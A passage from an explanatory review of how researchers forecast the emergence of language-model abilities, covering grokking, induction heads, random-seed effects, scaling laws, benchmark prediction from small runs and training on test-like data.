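The best-studied case is grokking. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 90 + 10 is 3. The network was trained on half of all possible division problems on such a clock and tested on the rest. Each number was given as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the symbols themselves showed that 4 comes after 3. Within 1,000 steps the network answered the training problems almost perfectly, but this looked like memorising because it did no better than chance on the unseen problems. Its answers to those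 barely improved until step 100,000. By about step one million, it answered nearly all of them correctly.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. In a related task, when the network was trained on about 25–30% of the problems, removing one percentage point lengthened the typical delay by 40–50%. Weight decay, a setting that constantly pulls a network's parameters towards zero, more than halved the data needed compared with most of the other changes tested.

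Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network was doing. Theirs added numbers on a clock with 113 hours. It had learned to turn each number a into an angle, w × a, where w is a multiple of 2π/113. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. For every possible answer c, the network computes

cos(w × (a + b − c))

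which is largest when c is the correct sum. The network does this for five values of w at once, and the five waves all peak together only at the right answer. To test the explanation, Nanda and colleagues removed the parts of the calculation that used those five values, and the network fell back to guessing. Removing the other 95% made it slightly better.

Once the researchers knew the method the network had learned, they could track it through training. They measured how well the network did with only the five key values, and how much worse it did without them. Both measures changed steadily well before the score on unseen problems moved. The researchers divided training into three periods. In the first, the network memorises the examples. In the second, it builds the circular calculation alongside its memorised answers. In the third, weight decay removes the memorised answers and the score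 rises suddenly, although the network has already learned the general method by then.

This helps forecasters because progress can be measurable even while a score stays flat. But Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know what to measure. Forecasters could use these measures to detect early that another network is learning clock addition, but not to anticipate an ability that no network has yet acquired.

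Grokking also depends on how a network is trained, not just on the task. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in networks trained on arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or a similar setting. A forecaster would therefore need to know the training settings in some detail, but a scaling law with terms only for size, data and compute omits them.

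It is less clear how much of this carries over to large language models, which usually see each piece of text about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten snapshots from the training of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. They report that loss on some training text settled long before scores on related test questions rose, and that the delay was longer for harder material. Scores on mathematics and code improved only after the model had memorised far more text than it needed for common-sense questions.

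Li and colleagues' clearest graphs are weaker evidence than they look. The team grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, so each group was bound to show a rise at about that time. They also concentrated on training text that the model memorised early, which leaves the most room for a delay. The broader pattern, in which different subjects improve at different times, is more convincing because it doesn't depend on this grouping.

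### Circuits for learning from the prompt

Language models can pick up a pattern from their input without further training. For example, a model given a few English words with their French translations may continue the list. Part of this ability comes from a mechanism called an induction head, which researchers have reverse-engineered.

A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which takes information selectively from earlier tokens. Suppose a story mentions "Marta Kowalczyk" and later uses "Marta" again. One head, in an early layer, has marked each token with the token before it, so "Kowalczyk" carries the mark "Marta". A second head, in a later layer, matches the repeated "Marta" to that mark and makes "Kowalczyk" a more likely next word. This second head is called the induction head. The mechanism works with names that the model has never seen, and it needs at least two layers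 in ordinary small models.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. They measured learning from the prompt by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, this advantage rose sharply as induction heads formed, and the training loss showed a bump at the same time. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads could form earlier or later, the timing of the rise changed too. Switching the heads off in small models removed most of the advantage. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that induction heads also formed alongside a sudden drop in loss in a small network that had to learn labels from its prompt. After the drop, the network's accuracy reached 99.99%.

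Olsson and colleagues hypothesize that induction heads account for most learning from the prompt, but their evidence for large models is mostly correlational. Yin and Steinhardt later attributed the ability to learn a task from a few examples to different heads. The role of induction heads in copying is much better established than their role in everything else models do with a prompt.

If a circuit causes a jump, one could try to predict when the circuit will form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula that needs only two settings, both known before training:

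U = 573,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of updates to the model before induction heads begin to form, B is the number of texts in each update, and C is the length of each text in tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates. Doubling the length of the texts cuts that by about a third. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference. The predicted and observed numbers of updates had a correlation of 0.986. Aoyama and colleagues estimated the formula from runs of this kind, though, so the correlation mostly measures how well the formula fits such runs. Repeating six of the configurations with different random starting conditions barely changed the results.

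The formula is specific to ordinary text. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified artificial task, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the prompt's length. In Aoyama and colleagues' runs, by contrast, the heads formed after fewer updates when texts were longer, which they attribute to the larger number of tokens in each update. Changing only how often phrases were repeated did not significantly change when the heads began to form, though it did affect how fast they then strengthened.

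### Different random starts

A training run begins with random parameters and usually takes its data in a random order. Researchers control both with a number called a seed. Two runs that differ only in their seeds normally reach almost the same loss but can end up with different abilities.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The probability of success rose fairly gradually with model size.

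A made-up example shows how a gradual rise can look sudden. Suppose that 20% of training runs succeed at a small size, 50% at a medium size and 80% at a large one, and that successful runs score 90 and failed runs score 0. The average score rises evenly, from 18 to 45 to 72. But a developer who trains one model of each size will probably see a failure at the small size and a success at the large one, and may conclude that the ability has a threshold between them. With other random seeds, the same three sizes can give a jump in a different place, or a decline.

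Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the two groups were an effect of scoring. They replaced the all-or-nothing score with the loss on the worst digit of each answer, which changes smoothly, and the models still fell into two groups. So Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover this case. There was also a real threshold, but it was lower than a single series of runs would suggest. Some models began to succeed at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most did.

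For a more realistic test, the researchers took Qwen2.5 models, erased part of the final layers, and retrained each model with 80 seeds on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, runs of the 500-million-parameter model split into one group that scored near 0% and another that scored 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored at least about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. A score near zero therefore means that the model wasn't producing valid answers. The two groups differed mostly in whether they had learned the multiple-choice format, which is a much smaller step than learning the subjects.

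Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the internal cause of emergent abilities. They used Pythia, a family of public models with many training snapshots, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated string of digits. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some smaller ones never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

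For each model that succeeded, the researchers compared the snapshot just before the change with the one just after. They copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later snapshot into the earlier one, changing nothing else. This recovered most of the missing performance on the digit task and three others. Each task was a single prompt, so the exact timings are weak evidence about broader abilities, but the intervention shows that the earlier snapshot performed worse mainly because it lacked these patterns.

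Chance also affects how a network solves a task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the values of w that a clock-arithmetic network uses back to its random starting parameters. But Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed at nearly the same point whatever the seed, while Baherwani and colleagues found that when a model first answered a particular prompt correctly varied widely between seeds. It may be easier to predict when a common circuit will form than when a model will be able to use it for one task.

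### Forecasting the moment of emergence

Many researchers have reported warning signs of emergence, but few have tested them as forecasts. Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a manuscript dated July 2026, sets stricter conditions. A forecaster watches a training run and may raise an alarm once. The alarm counts only if it comes before the ability appears, and the forecaster must also give an interval for when the ability will appear. Howe then counts how often the forecaster raises an alarm in runs where the ability never appears.

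The ability is copying with an induction head. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, changing only the random seed. A network counted as having the ability once repetition lowered its loss by at least 2, which means it gave the correct token roughly seven times as much probability. The networks reached this threshold between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

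The alarm tracked the first half of the circuit, the head that marks each token with the one before it, and went off when that head's score reached 0.10. The order of the 30 alarms almost exactly matched the order in which the abilities appeared (rank correlation 0.977). The alarm typically came 975 steps before the ability, about 15% of the run. Howe also tried the training loss as the alarm, choosing the best threshold in hindsight. The loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, by which time the change was already under way.

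Howe used 15 of the runs to set the width of the interval, and the other 15 all fell inside it. The interval was 300 steps wide. Without the alarm, a forecast covering the full range of the 30 runs would have needed an interval of 1,750 steps, about six times as wide.

To test for false alarms, Howe also trained networks that could not acquire the ability. Ten were trained on a language without repetition, which gave them nothing to copy, and five had only one layer. None set off the alarm. Howe then publicly committed to the rule and applied it to new kinds of run.

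| Test | Arrivals inside the interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original language, unused runs | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| "Trap" language, first half of the circuit only | – | 10 of 10 |
| "Trap" language, two signs together | – | 0 of 10 |

The "trap" was an attempt to break the rule. In this language, knowing the previous token helps a network even when it has nothing to copy, so the first half of the circuit forms for a different reason. The alarm went off in all ten networks that could never acquire the ability. Howe fixed this by also requiring a slight improvement in copying itself at the same time. The combined alarm gave no false alarms and typically went off 1,900 steps in advance.

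The fixed interval also turned out to be a coincidence of the settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, more than doubled the gap between alarm and ability. So did halving the number of texts per update. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the way, about 84%. That gives a better rule:

time of arrival ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

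For an alarm at step 5,000, this version of the rule predicts arrival at about step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. Howe tested it on five new runs with a learning rate not used to develop the rule, and all five fell inside the predicted range.

Howe's list of failures is nearly as useful as the successes. In an earlier part of the project, which used 466 grokking runs, one forecaster typically gave 10,400 steps of warning. It stopped giving any warning when Howe changed how the networks were trained, because the features that had kept it from raising false alarms no longer meant the same thing. Another method mostly detected Howe's own changes to the training, which made it appear to give 34,200 steps of warning. It would have looked like the best result in the paper if Howe had not included runs in which nothing emerged.

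Public models offer some support outside these tiny networks. After about 1.07 billion tokens of training, Pythia had formed the first half of the circuit but not the induction head. The induction head appeared by the next available snapshot, at about 2.1 billion tokens. The order was the same in two generations of OLMo, a family of models from another developer. But each design has only one run, so these models can't show whether the method predicts differences between runs.

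The results are strong, but they cover only one simple ability in two-layer networks. With no false alarms in 33 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. The bigger obstacle is that Howe knew beforehand which circuit copying needs and which part of it forms first. Nobody knows these things for most abilities that worry people. A company training its largest model also has only one run, with no matching runs in which the ability can't appear. Howe suggests that companies could do such runs at a smaller scale, but somebody would still have to name the ability first.

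Howe's alarm comes during training, after about five-sixths of the wait. It might give a developer time to pause a run or prepare a safeguard, but it comes too late to help decide whether to start the run. Of the methods here, only the formula by Aoyama and colleagues makes a forecast before training, and it predicts only when copying will appear, not what a model will do with it.

### Omitted causes, measurement and chance

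A jump that disappears when the same answers are scored differently is an effect of measurement. If the GPT-3 models' per-digit accuracy had been rising steadily all along, nothing unexpected happened inside them when their addition scores jumped. A forecaster who extended the flat part of the score curve was still wrong, but not because they had overlooked a cause in training. A larger test and a record of partly correct answers could have corrected the forecast.

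Induction heads are the closest match to a neglected mechanism. A forecast based on size, data and compute has no term for whether a model has formed a particular circuit, even though the circuit changes what the model can do. As with the lithium in Castle Bravo, how much the omitted cause matters depends on how much adding it changes the result. Baherwani and colleagues tested this by copying attention patterns into the earlier snapshot, and Olsson and colleagues did the reverse by switching heads off.

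Grokking combines a scoring effect with a neglected mechanism. It looks sudden largely because the score stays flat while the circular calculation grows steadily. But training accuracy doesn't reveal what causes the eventual success, and someone who stopped watching at step 10,000 would have been completely wrong about what the network could learn.

Scores differ between seeds by chance, but a single range around the average doesn't describe these differences well. In the made-up example with three model sizes, medium-size models score either near 90 or near 0. Their average is 45, so a forecast of 45 ± 10 would be wrong every time. A better forecast would give each of the two outcomes a 50% chance.

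None of these experiments shows that an omitted circuit caused a surprise in a leading model. The best-understood circuits perform copying and clock arithmetic, and no published forecast with a stated range failed because of them. Wei and colleagues' examples have the same weakness, because they measure surprise against a trend line that a forecaster might have drawn rather than a published forecast.

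## Predicting benchmark scores from smaller training runs

A developer can train a series of small models with the recipe planned for a large one and extrapolate from their results, rather than from the scores of older models. This method predicts the large model's loss well but its scores on particular benchmarks much less well, and since 2023 researchers have learned a good deal about why.

### The scaling law for loss

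The scaling law given earlier has a single term for compute. A longer version separates the size of the model from the amount of text, and gives the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

The floor, e, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The term a/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and b/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text. Researchers find the five constants (e, a, α, b and β) by fitting the formula to small runs.

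Suppose, using invented numbers, that e is 1.7 and that a model's limited size adds 0.4 to the loss and its limited training text adds 0.5, for a total of 2.6. If α and β are both 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the 0.4, because 10^0.3 is about 2, and the loss would fall to 2.4. Using ten times as much text as well would lower it to 2.15. But with the original amount of text, no number of parameters could bring the loss below 2.2.

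Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training compute C is roughly 6 × N × D. If a developer divides the compute between parameters and text in the best possible way, the formula reduces to the earlier one in compute alone:

L − e ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With both exponents at 0.3, the combined exponent is 0.15, and each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss above the floor by about 29%. A developer needs the longer formula if they depart from the best division of compute between model size and training text, for instance by training a small model on extra text so that it takes less compute to run.

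*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used 221 published runs with up to 4 billion parameters to predict the loss of 23 larger ones. The average error was 1.3% for a power law and 0.8% for a more flexible surface. On another family of models, the formula without the floor, e, predicted a loss about 0.5 too low at 12 billion parameters. Putting e back cut the average error on a word-prediction test from 22% to 6% with one version of the training data, and to 10% with another. The floor is easy to overlook in small runs, where it makes up a smaller share of the loss.

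Researchers have disagreed about how small the small runs can be. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of 268 million. Success depended mostly on how thoroughly they had tuned settings such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, they could not fit a reliable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Light tuning therefore lowers the performance of the smallest models most, which distorts the fitted curve.

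Even with good tuning, the law is reliable only so far beyond the data. When the researchers fitted it to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but gave very different values for e, the floor. This matters when choosing between designs. In a comparison of two ways of arranging a transformer's layers, one seemed likely to overtake the other at sizes beyond those tested if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one.

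### From loss to score

The second step of the two-step forecast converts the predicted loss into a benchmark score, usually with this S-shaped curve:

S = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp((L − m)/w))

Here g is the score from guessing, m is the loss at which the score is halfway between g and perfect, and w controls how gradually the score rises as loss falls.

Suppose a developer has trained three small models, with losses of 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6, and expects the large model to reach a loss of 2.0. The benchmark has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. The table gives the percentage scores under three invented curves.

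| Loss | Curve A (m = 2.2, w = 0.08) | Curve B (m = 2.0, w = 0.12) | Curve C (m = 1.7, w = 0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (small model) | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| 2.8 (small model) | 25.0 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 2.6 (small model) | 25.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| 2.4 | 30.7 | 27.6 | 26.5 |
| 2.2 | 62.5 | 36.9 | 29.4 |
| 2.0 (planned model) | 94.3 | 62.5 | 36.9 |

On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 25% is about 1.4 points. The three curves differ by at most 0.2 points at the small models' losses, so the developer cannot choose between them. Their predictions for the large model's score range from 37% to 94%, so the score forecast would be useless even if the loss forecast were perfect. A fourth model with a loss of 2.4 would help to rule out curve A but would barely help to distinguish B from C.

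On the steep part of curve A, predicting a loss of 2.15 instead of 2.20 raises the forecast score from 62.5% to about 74%. A 2% error in loss, hardly larger than the errors of the best published fits, therefore causes an 11-point error in the forecast score.

Real forecasts have failed like this. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, an American mathematics competition, using model size instead of loss. The curve predicted a score close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

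### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a scaling law with a floor on the loss to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal codebase. It made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using partial results.

OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It skipped the loss step and fitted a power law to the pass rate, the share of attempts at a problem that succeed:

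−(average of ln(pass rate)) = A × C^(−k)

On this logarithmic scale, going from 1% to 10% on a problem counts as much as going from 10% to 100%, so slow progress on hard problems is visible early. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, and OpenAI could not estimate very low pass rates, so it left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

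This forecast is better than most AI forecasts because OpenAI recorded its predictions before it knew the results. But OpenAI published no range around them, so we can't tell whether the miss on the easiest group of problems was a surprise or ordinary error. It made the HumanEval predictions after training had begun but before it finished, though it used only information available before training. It also left out the 15 problems where a sudden new ability would have shown.

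OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on Hindsight Neglect, a task that involves judging whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even when the outcome suggests otherwise. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew, but GPT-4 did well, so extending the trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline. The forecasts also didn't cover the exams GPT-4 became known for, such as a simulated bar exam on which GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 around the top tenth.

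### How often scores follow a regular curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how typical the successes are. Using results from an earlier study that had trained many models and tested them on 46 tasks, they plotted the score on each task against pretraining loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved along a smooth curve simple enough to extrapolate. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, went up and down, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

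They also found that the pattern can change with seemingly minor details. To compare models trained on different texts, a researcher has to measure their loss on some common text. On one task about answering questions in conversation, which of two training sets looked better depended on whether loss was measured on web pages or computer code. The team then compared results on ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell with scale in one group's models but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences.

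The 39% figure is probably not a fixed property of language models. A yes-or-no reading test showed no trend in one group's results because the models covered too narrow a range of loss, but a trend began to emerge in the other group's results, where the models covered a wider range. Some of the irregular tasks might look regular with larger models, more test questions or a different way of scoring. Lourie, Hu and Cho say their result describes current practice and accept that better techniques may overcome the difficulties.

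*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a difficulty specific to predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models put on the wrong options. A small model might give the right answer a probability of 20% and each wrong one 10%, and so get the question right. A larger model might give the right answer 30% but one wrong answer 35%, and so get the question wrong. A forecast based only on the probability of the right answer misses this, so the forecaster also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

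Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. This team at Apple argues that the two-step method compounds the errors of both steps, and that going straight from compute to score works better. Their formula is

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the share of questions answered correctly, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. When they fitted the formula to the smaller runs and predicted models with up to 6.7 times as much compute, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. The worst case was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 5.6 points.

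The two results are compatible, and the choice of tasks explains most of the difference. Krajewski and colleagues used a dozen popular benchmarks on which their models were clearly improving, and dropped every run that scored less than five points above guessing when fitting the formula. Lourie, Hu and Cho kept all the tasks in the older study, including those on which scores barely changed. The Apple team also kept the ratio of text to parameters fixed for its main formula and extrapolated only a short way. Its result is useful to a developer whose small models can already do some of the task, but it doesn't help predict an ability that none of them has.

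### When the small models score zero

Researchers have tried several ways of getting information out of models that fail a benchmark completely. The simplest is to let the model try each problem many times. A model with a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem will almost always fail on a single attempt, but has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand independent attempts.

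In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) applied this to the Pythia models, using 128 problems each from GSM8K and a harder mathematics test. They held out the largest model and predicted its GSM8K results from models trained with less compute. With one or 100 attempts per problem, the forecasts became reliable once the smaller training runs included some with at least about a hundredth of the largest model's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the forecasts required runs with about a thirtieth. The remaining error was around 10% of the negative logarithm of the success rate. For a model that solves 5% of problems, that would mean a forecast between about 3.7% and 6.7%.

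They also tried predicting success from the probability a model assigns to a correct written solution. The constants in that formula were stable even when fitted to models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target, but the forecasts were no more accurate overall than those based on compute. Before training, a forecaster would also have to predict the probability that the large model will assign to those solutions, so the first of the two steps is still needed.

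Van Adrichem and colleagues made the problems easier instead. They gave each model part of a worked solution, either the beginning of it or the whole text with some words hidden, and varied how much they revealed. In a third method, a stronger model that could see the solution influenced the weaker model's choice of each word. Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored almost zero without any. They then fitted one formula to all the results. Leaving out the constants that set its floor and ceiling, it is

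score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

where C is the logarithm of compute (or of model size) and H is the amount of help. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark. The formula implies that help and compute are interchangeable at a fixed rate. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 6, for instance, raising H by 0.5 would add as much to the score as about 30 times more compute.

The main test used Delphi, a series of models built for studying scale. The version with the stronger helper predicted the largest model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points, using runs with at most a thousandth of that model's compute. Across this series and several families of released models, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The forecasts for released models used truncation and hiding words. In 17 of 19 comparisons that included Delphi, the average of these two was more accurate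 than the ordinary curve.

These are the most promising results so far for forecasting an ability that small models lack, but the test was easier than real forecasting. Van Adrichem and colleagues left out every combination of benchmark and model family in which all the models scored zero, because they considered these cases trivial to predict. A forecaster doesn't know beforehand which benchmarks will stay at zero, and it would be useful to know how often the method predicts a rise that doesn't happen. The method also needs a correct worked solution to each problem, which nobody has for the hardest open tasks. Its accuracy also depends heavily on repeated runs. The average error on Delphi was 3.3 points with several random seeds at most sizes, but 10.2 points with only the original seed at each size.

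The table compares these forecasts by how far they reached.

| Forecast | Target's compute ÷ largest fitted run's | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: HumanEval without the 15 hardest problems | 1,000 | close for five of six groups |
| Krajewski and colleagues: GSM8K | up to 6.7 | average error 5.6 points |
| Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues: GSM8K, one attempt | about 100 | limit of reliable forecasts |
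| van Adrichem and colleagues: GSM8K, ordinary curve | 10 | 12 points too low |
| van Adrichem and colleagues: GSM8K, ordinary curve | 1,000 | 13 points too low |
| van Adrichem and colleagues: GSM8K, hints from a stronger model | 1,000 | within 3 points |

The accuracy of these predictions also depends on whether the small models score above the benchmark's floor. On Delphi, the ordinary curve did almost as badly when predicting over a tenfold increase in compute as over a thousandfold increase, because models with a tenth of the target's compute were only just scoring above the floor. The Apple team had smaller errors when predicting the same benchmark over a similar distance. A tenth of its training text was mathematical reasoning, which probably helped its small models score above the floor sooner. OpenAI could predict over a thousandfold increase partly because it had removed the problems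 its small models couldn't solve. The metric matters too, since allowing many attempts or giving hints can produce a measurable trend where scores would otherwise all be zero.

### Finer signals than the average loss

A benchmark score records only whether the final answer is right, and an average loss treats every word alike. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes a method that runs an expert's written solution through a model and records, word by word, how the model's predictions compare, for example how highly it ranks the word the expert used. On tests that the researchers had held back, combinations of these measures ranked 18 reasoning models with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss. No single measure worked well everywhere, and even the best one, chosen with hindsight, reached only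 0.62.

Ranking finished models is easier than forecasting a new one. In a test closer to a developer's decision, the researchers used tiny models to predict which of 25 collections of text would produce the best 1-billion-parameter model. Their measures predicted this as well as direct testing did, using roughly 10,000 times less compute. This would help a developer choose training data, but it predicts only how the resulting models rank, not their scores.

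Other methods start after training has begun. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the histories of other models to predict the rest of a run from its first 20%. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave those curves the true future loss. The method also produces a range, which is rare in this field. Its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the actual results, so they were only slightly too narrow.

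Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave language models a similar task on 682 real training runs, along with each run's settings and code. The best models were about as good as the best curve-fitting program on smooth loss curves, and clearly better on the noisier rewards from reinforcement learning. No method could reliably predict which runs would fail.

In a smaller experiment relevant to neglected mechanisms, researchers trained sets of models in which a change to the code took effect only after the first 20% of the run, so the early curves showed no sign of it. Given a description of the change, two language models correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs. Picking whichever run was ahead at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time. Someone who understands training and knows what change is planned can sometimes predict an effect that can't be extrapolated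 from the early curves because it hasn't begun.

### Training on the test task

The scaling law includes the number of training tokens but not their content. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) showed how much that content can matter in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They distinguish training on the test questions themselves, which is cheating, from training on material like the test, such as other multiple-choice questions, which is legitimate and common. Developers can train on such material without intending to, by choosing whatever mix of text gives the best benchmark scores.

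They tested 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on the knowledge test MMLU and on GSM8K, and fitted this formula:

score = r + k × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new

Here r is the score from guessing, c is the point where scores begin to rise, and "new" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. Therefore, θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, which looks like rapid progress in how well developers use compute.

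The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had improved a lot and the newer ones little, as expected if the newer ones had already had such practice. To check this explanation, the researchers gave practice material to only some of the older models. This produced gaps of 9 and 22 points between those models and the other older ones, similar to the original gaps.

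The researchers also compared the models on two other tests. The newer models had no advantage when the researchers scored them by the probability they assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does. So the newer models' advantage on MMLU came mostly from being better at answering multiple-choice questions, and not necessarily from more knowledge. The multiple-choice format had also accounted for most of the split between seeds in the retrained Qwen2.5 models.

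Practice also moved the point at which the ability seemed to emerge. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After the models trained on 64,000 practice examples, scores began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about a twentieth of the compute. A straight line against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before practice and 95% after it. The original jump remained under the smoother Brier score, so the scoring rule wasn't responsible for it.

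*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) finetuned partly trained models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on a task, varying the amount of finetuning. With more finetuning, the ability appeared in weaker models. By measuring how this threshold shifts with the amount of finetuning, developers can estimate how strong a model must be to show the ability without any. On a grammar test, the full amount of finetuning moved the threshold below the weakest model available, so developers have to choose the amounts with some care.

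Later work suggests that even a modest change in the data mix can make a forecast inaccurate. In *Capability Salience Vector*, the two training sets that gave different scores at equal compute used the same sources in different proportions. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on the finding that models with equal loss have about equal abilities, which it checked on a few simple tasks for both of its transformer designs. But this holds only when the models are trained on the same text, so the paper recommends its method for comparing designs, not data.

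Practice material is a good candidate for a neglected mechanism. A GSM8K forecast that left it out would have been off by about 19 points, and a developer could have discovered its effect by giving a small model some extra training. On MMLU, much of the effect comes from how the test measures ability, since the newer models' advantage disappears when they no longer have to pick an answer from a list. Calling the gain real is more reasonable on GSM8K, because a person who wants a math problem solved doesn't care how the model learned to solve it.

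A developer can allow for this by using the planned mix of text in its small runs, though post-training may change the scores again. Outsiders rarely know what a company trained on. When a new model scores above the trend, they can't tell whether it learns better or had more practice unless the company releases the weights and they can give every model the same practice.

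## Capability gains added after pretraining

Small training runs mostly forecast what a model can do at the end of pretraining. The gains developers add afterwards are the strongest candidate for a neglected mechanism in AI. They seem to account for much of o3's lead over GPT-4o, since the two models had about the same pretraining loss.

### What developers add

The easiest way to improve a model's performance after pretraining is to change the prompt. A model often does better when a user shows it a few solved examples or asks it to work through a problem step by step, even though its weights stay the same.

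Further training changes the model. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes the model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. A model that has learned to reason at length this way is called a reasoning model.

The early reasoning models needed surprisingly little reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) on reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the compute it had used for pretraining. In a scaling law with α = 0.1, 3.75% more compute lowers the part of the loss above the floor by only about 0.4%. A forecaster who treated reinforcement learning only as extra training compute would therefore have expected almost no effect.

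Tools, scaffolding and more run-time compute can also raise scores. Developers use the extra compute either to let the model reason for longer or to have it make many attempts and pick one. Picking is easy if a program can check the answers. Otherwise, the developer can take the most common answer or have a second model rate the candidates.

### A gain expressed as training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published experiments on techniques for improving models after pretraining, a year before reasoning models arrived. It calls these techniques "post-training enhancements", although some, such as better prompts, involve no training. A five-point improvement may mean much more on one benchmark than on another, so the paper converts each gain into the extra training compute that would produce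 the same improvement.

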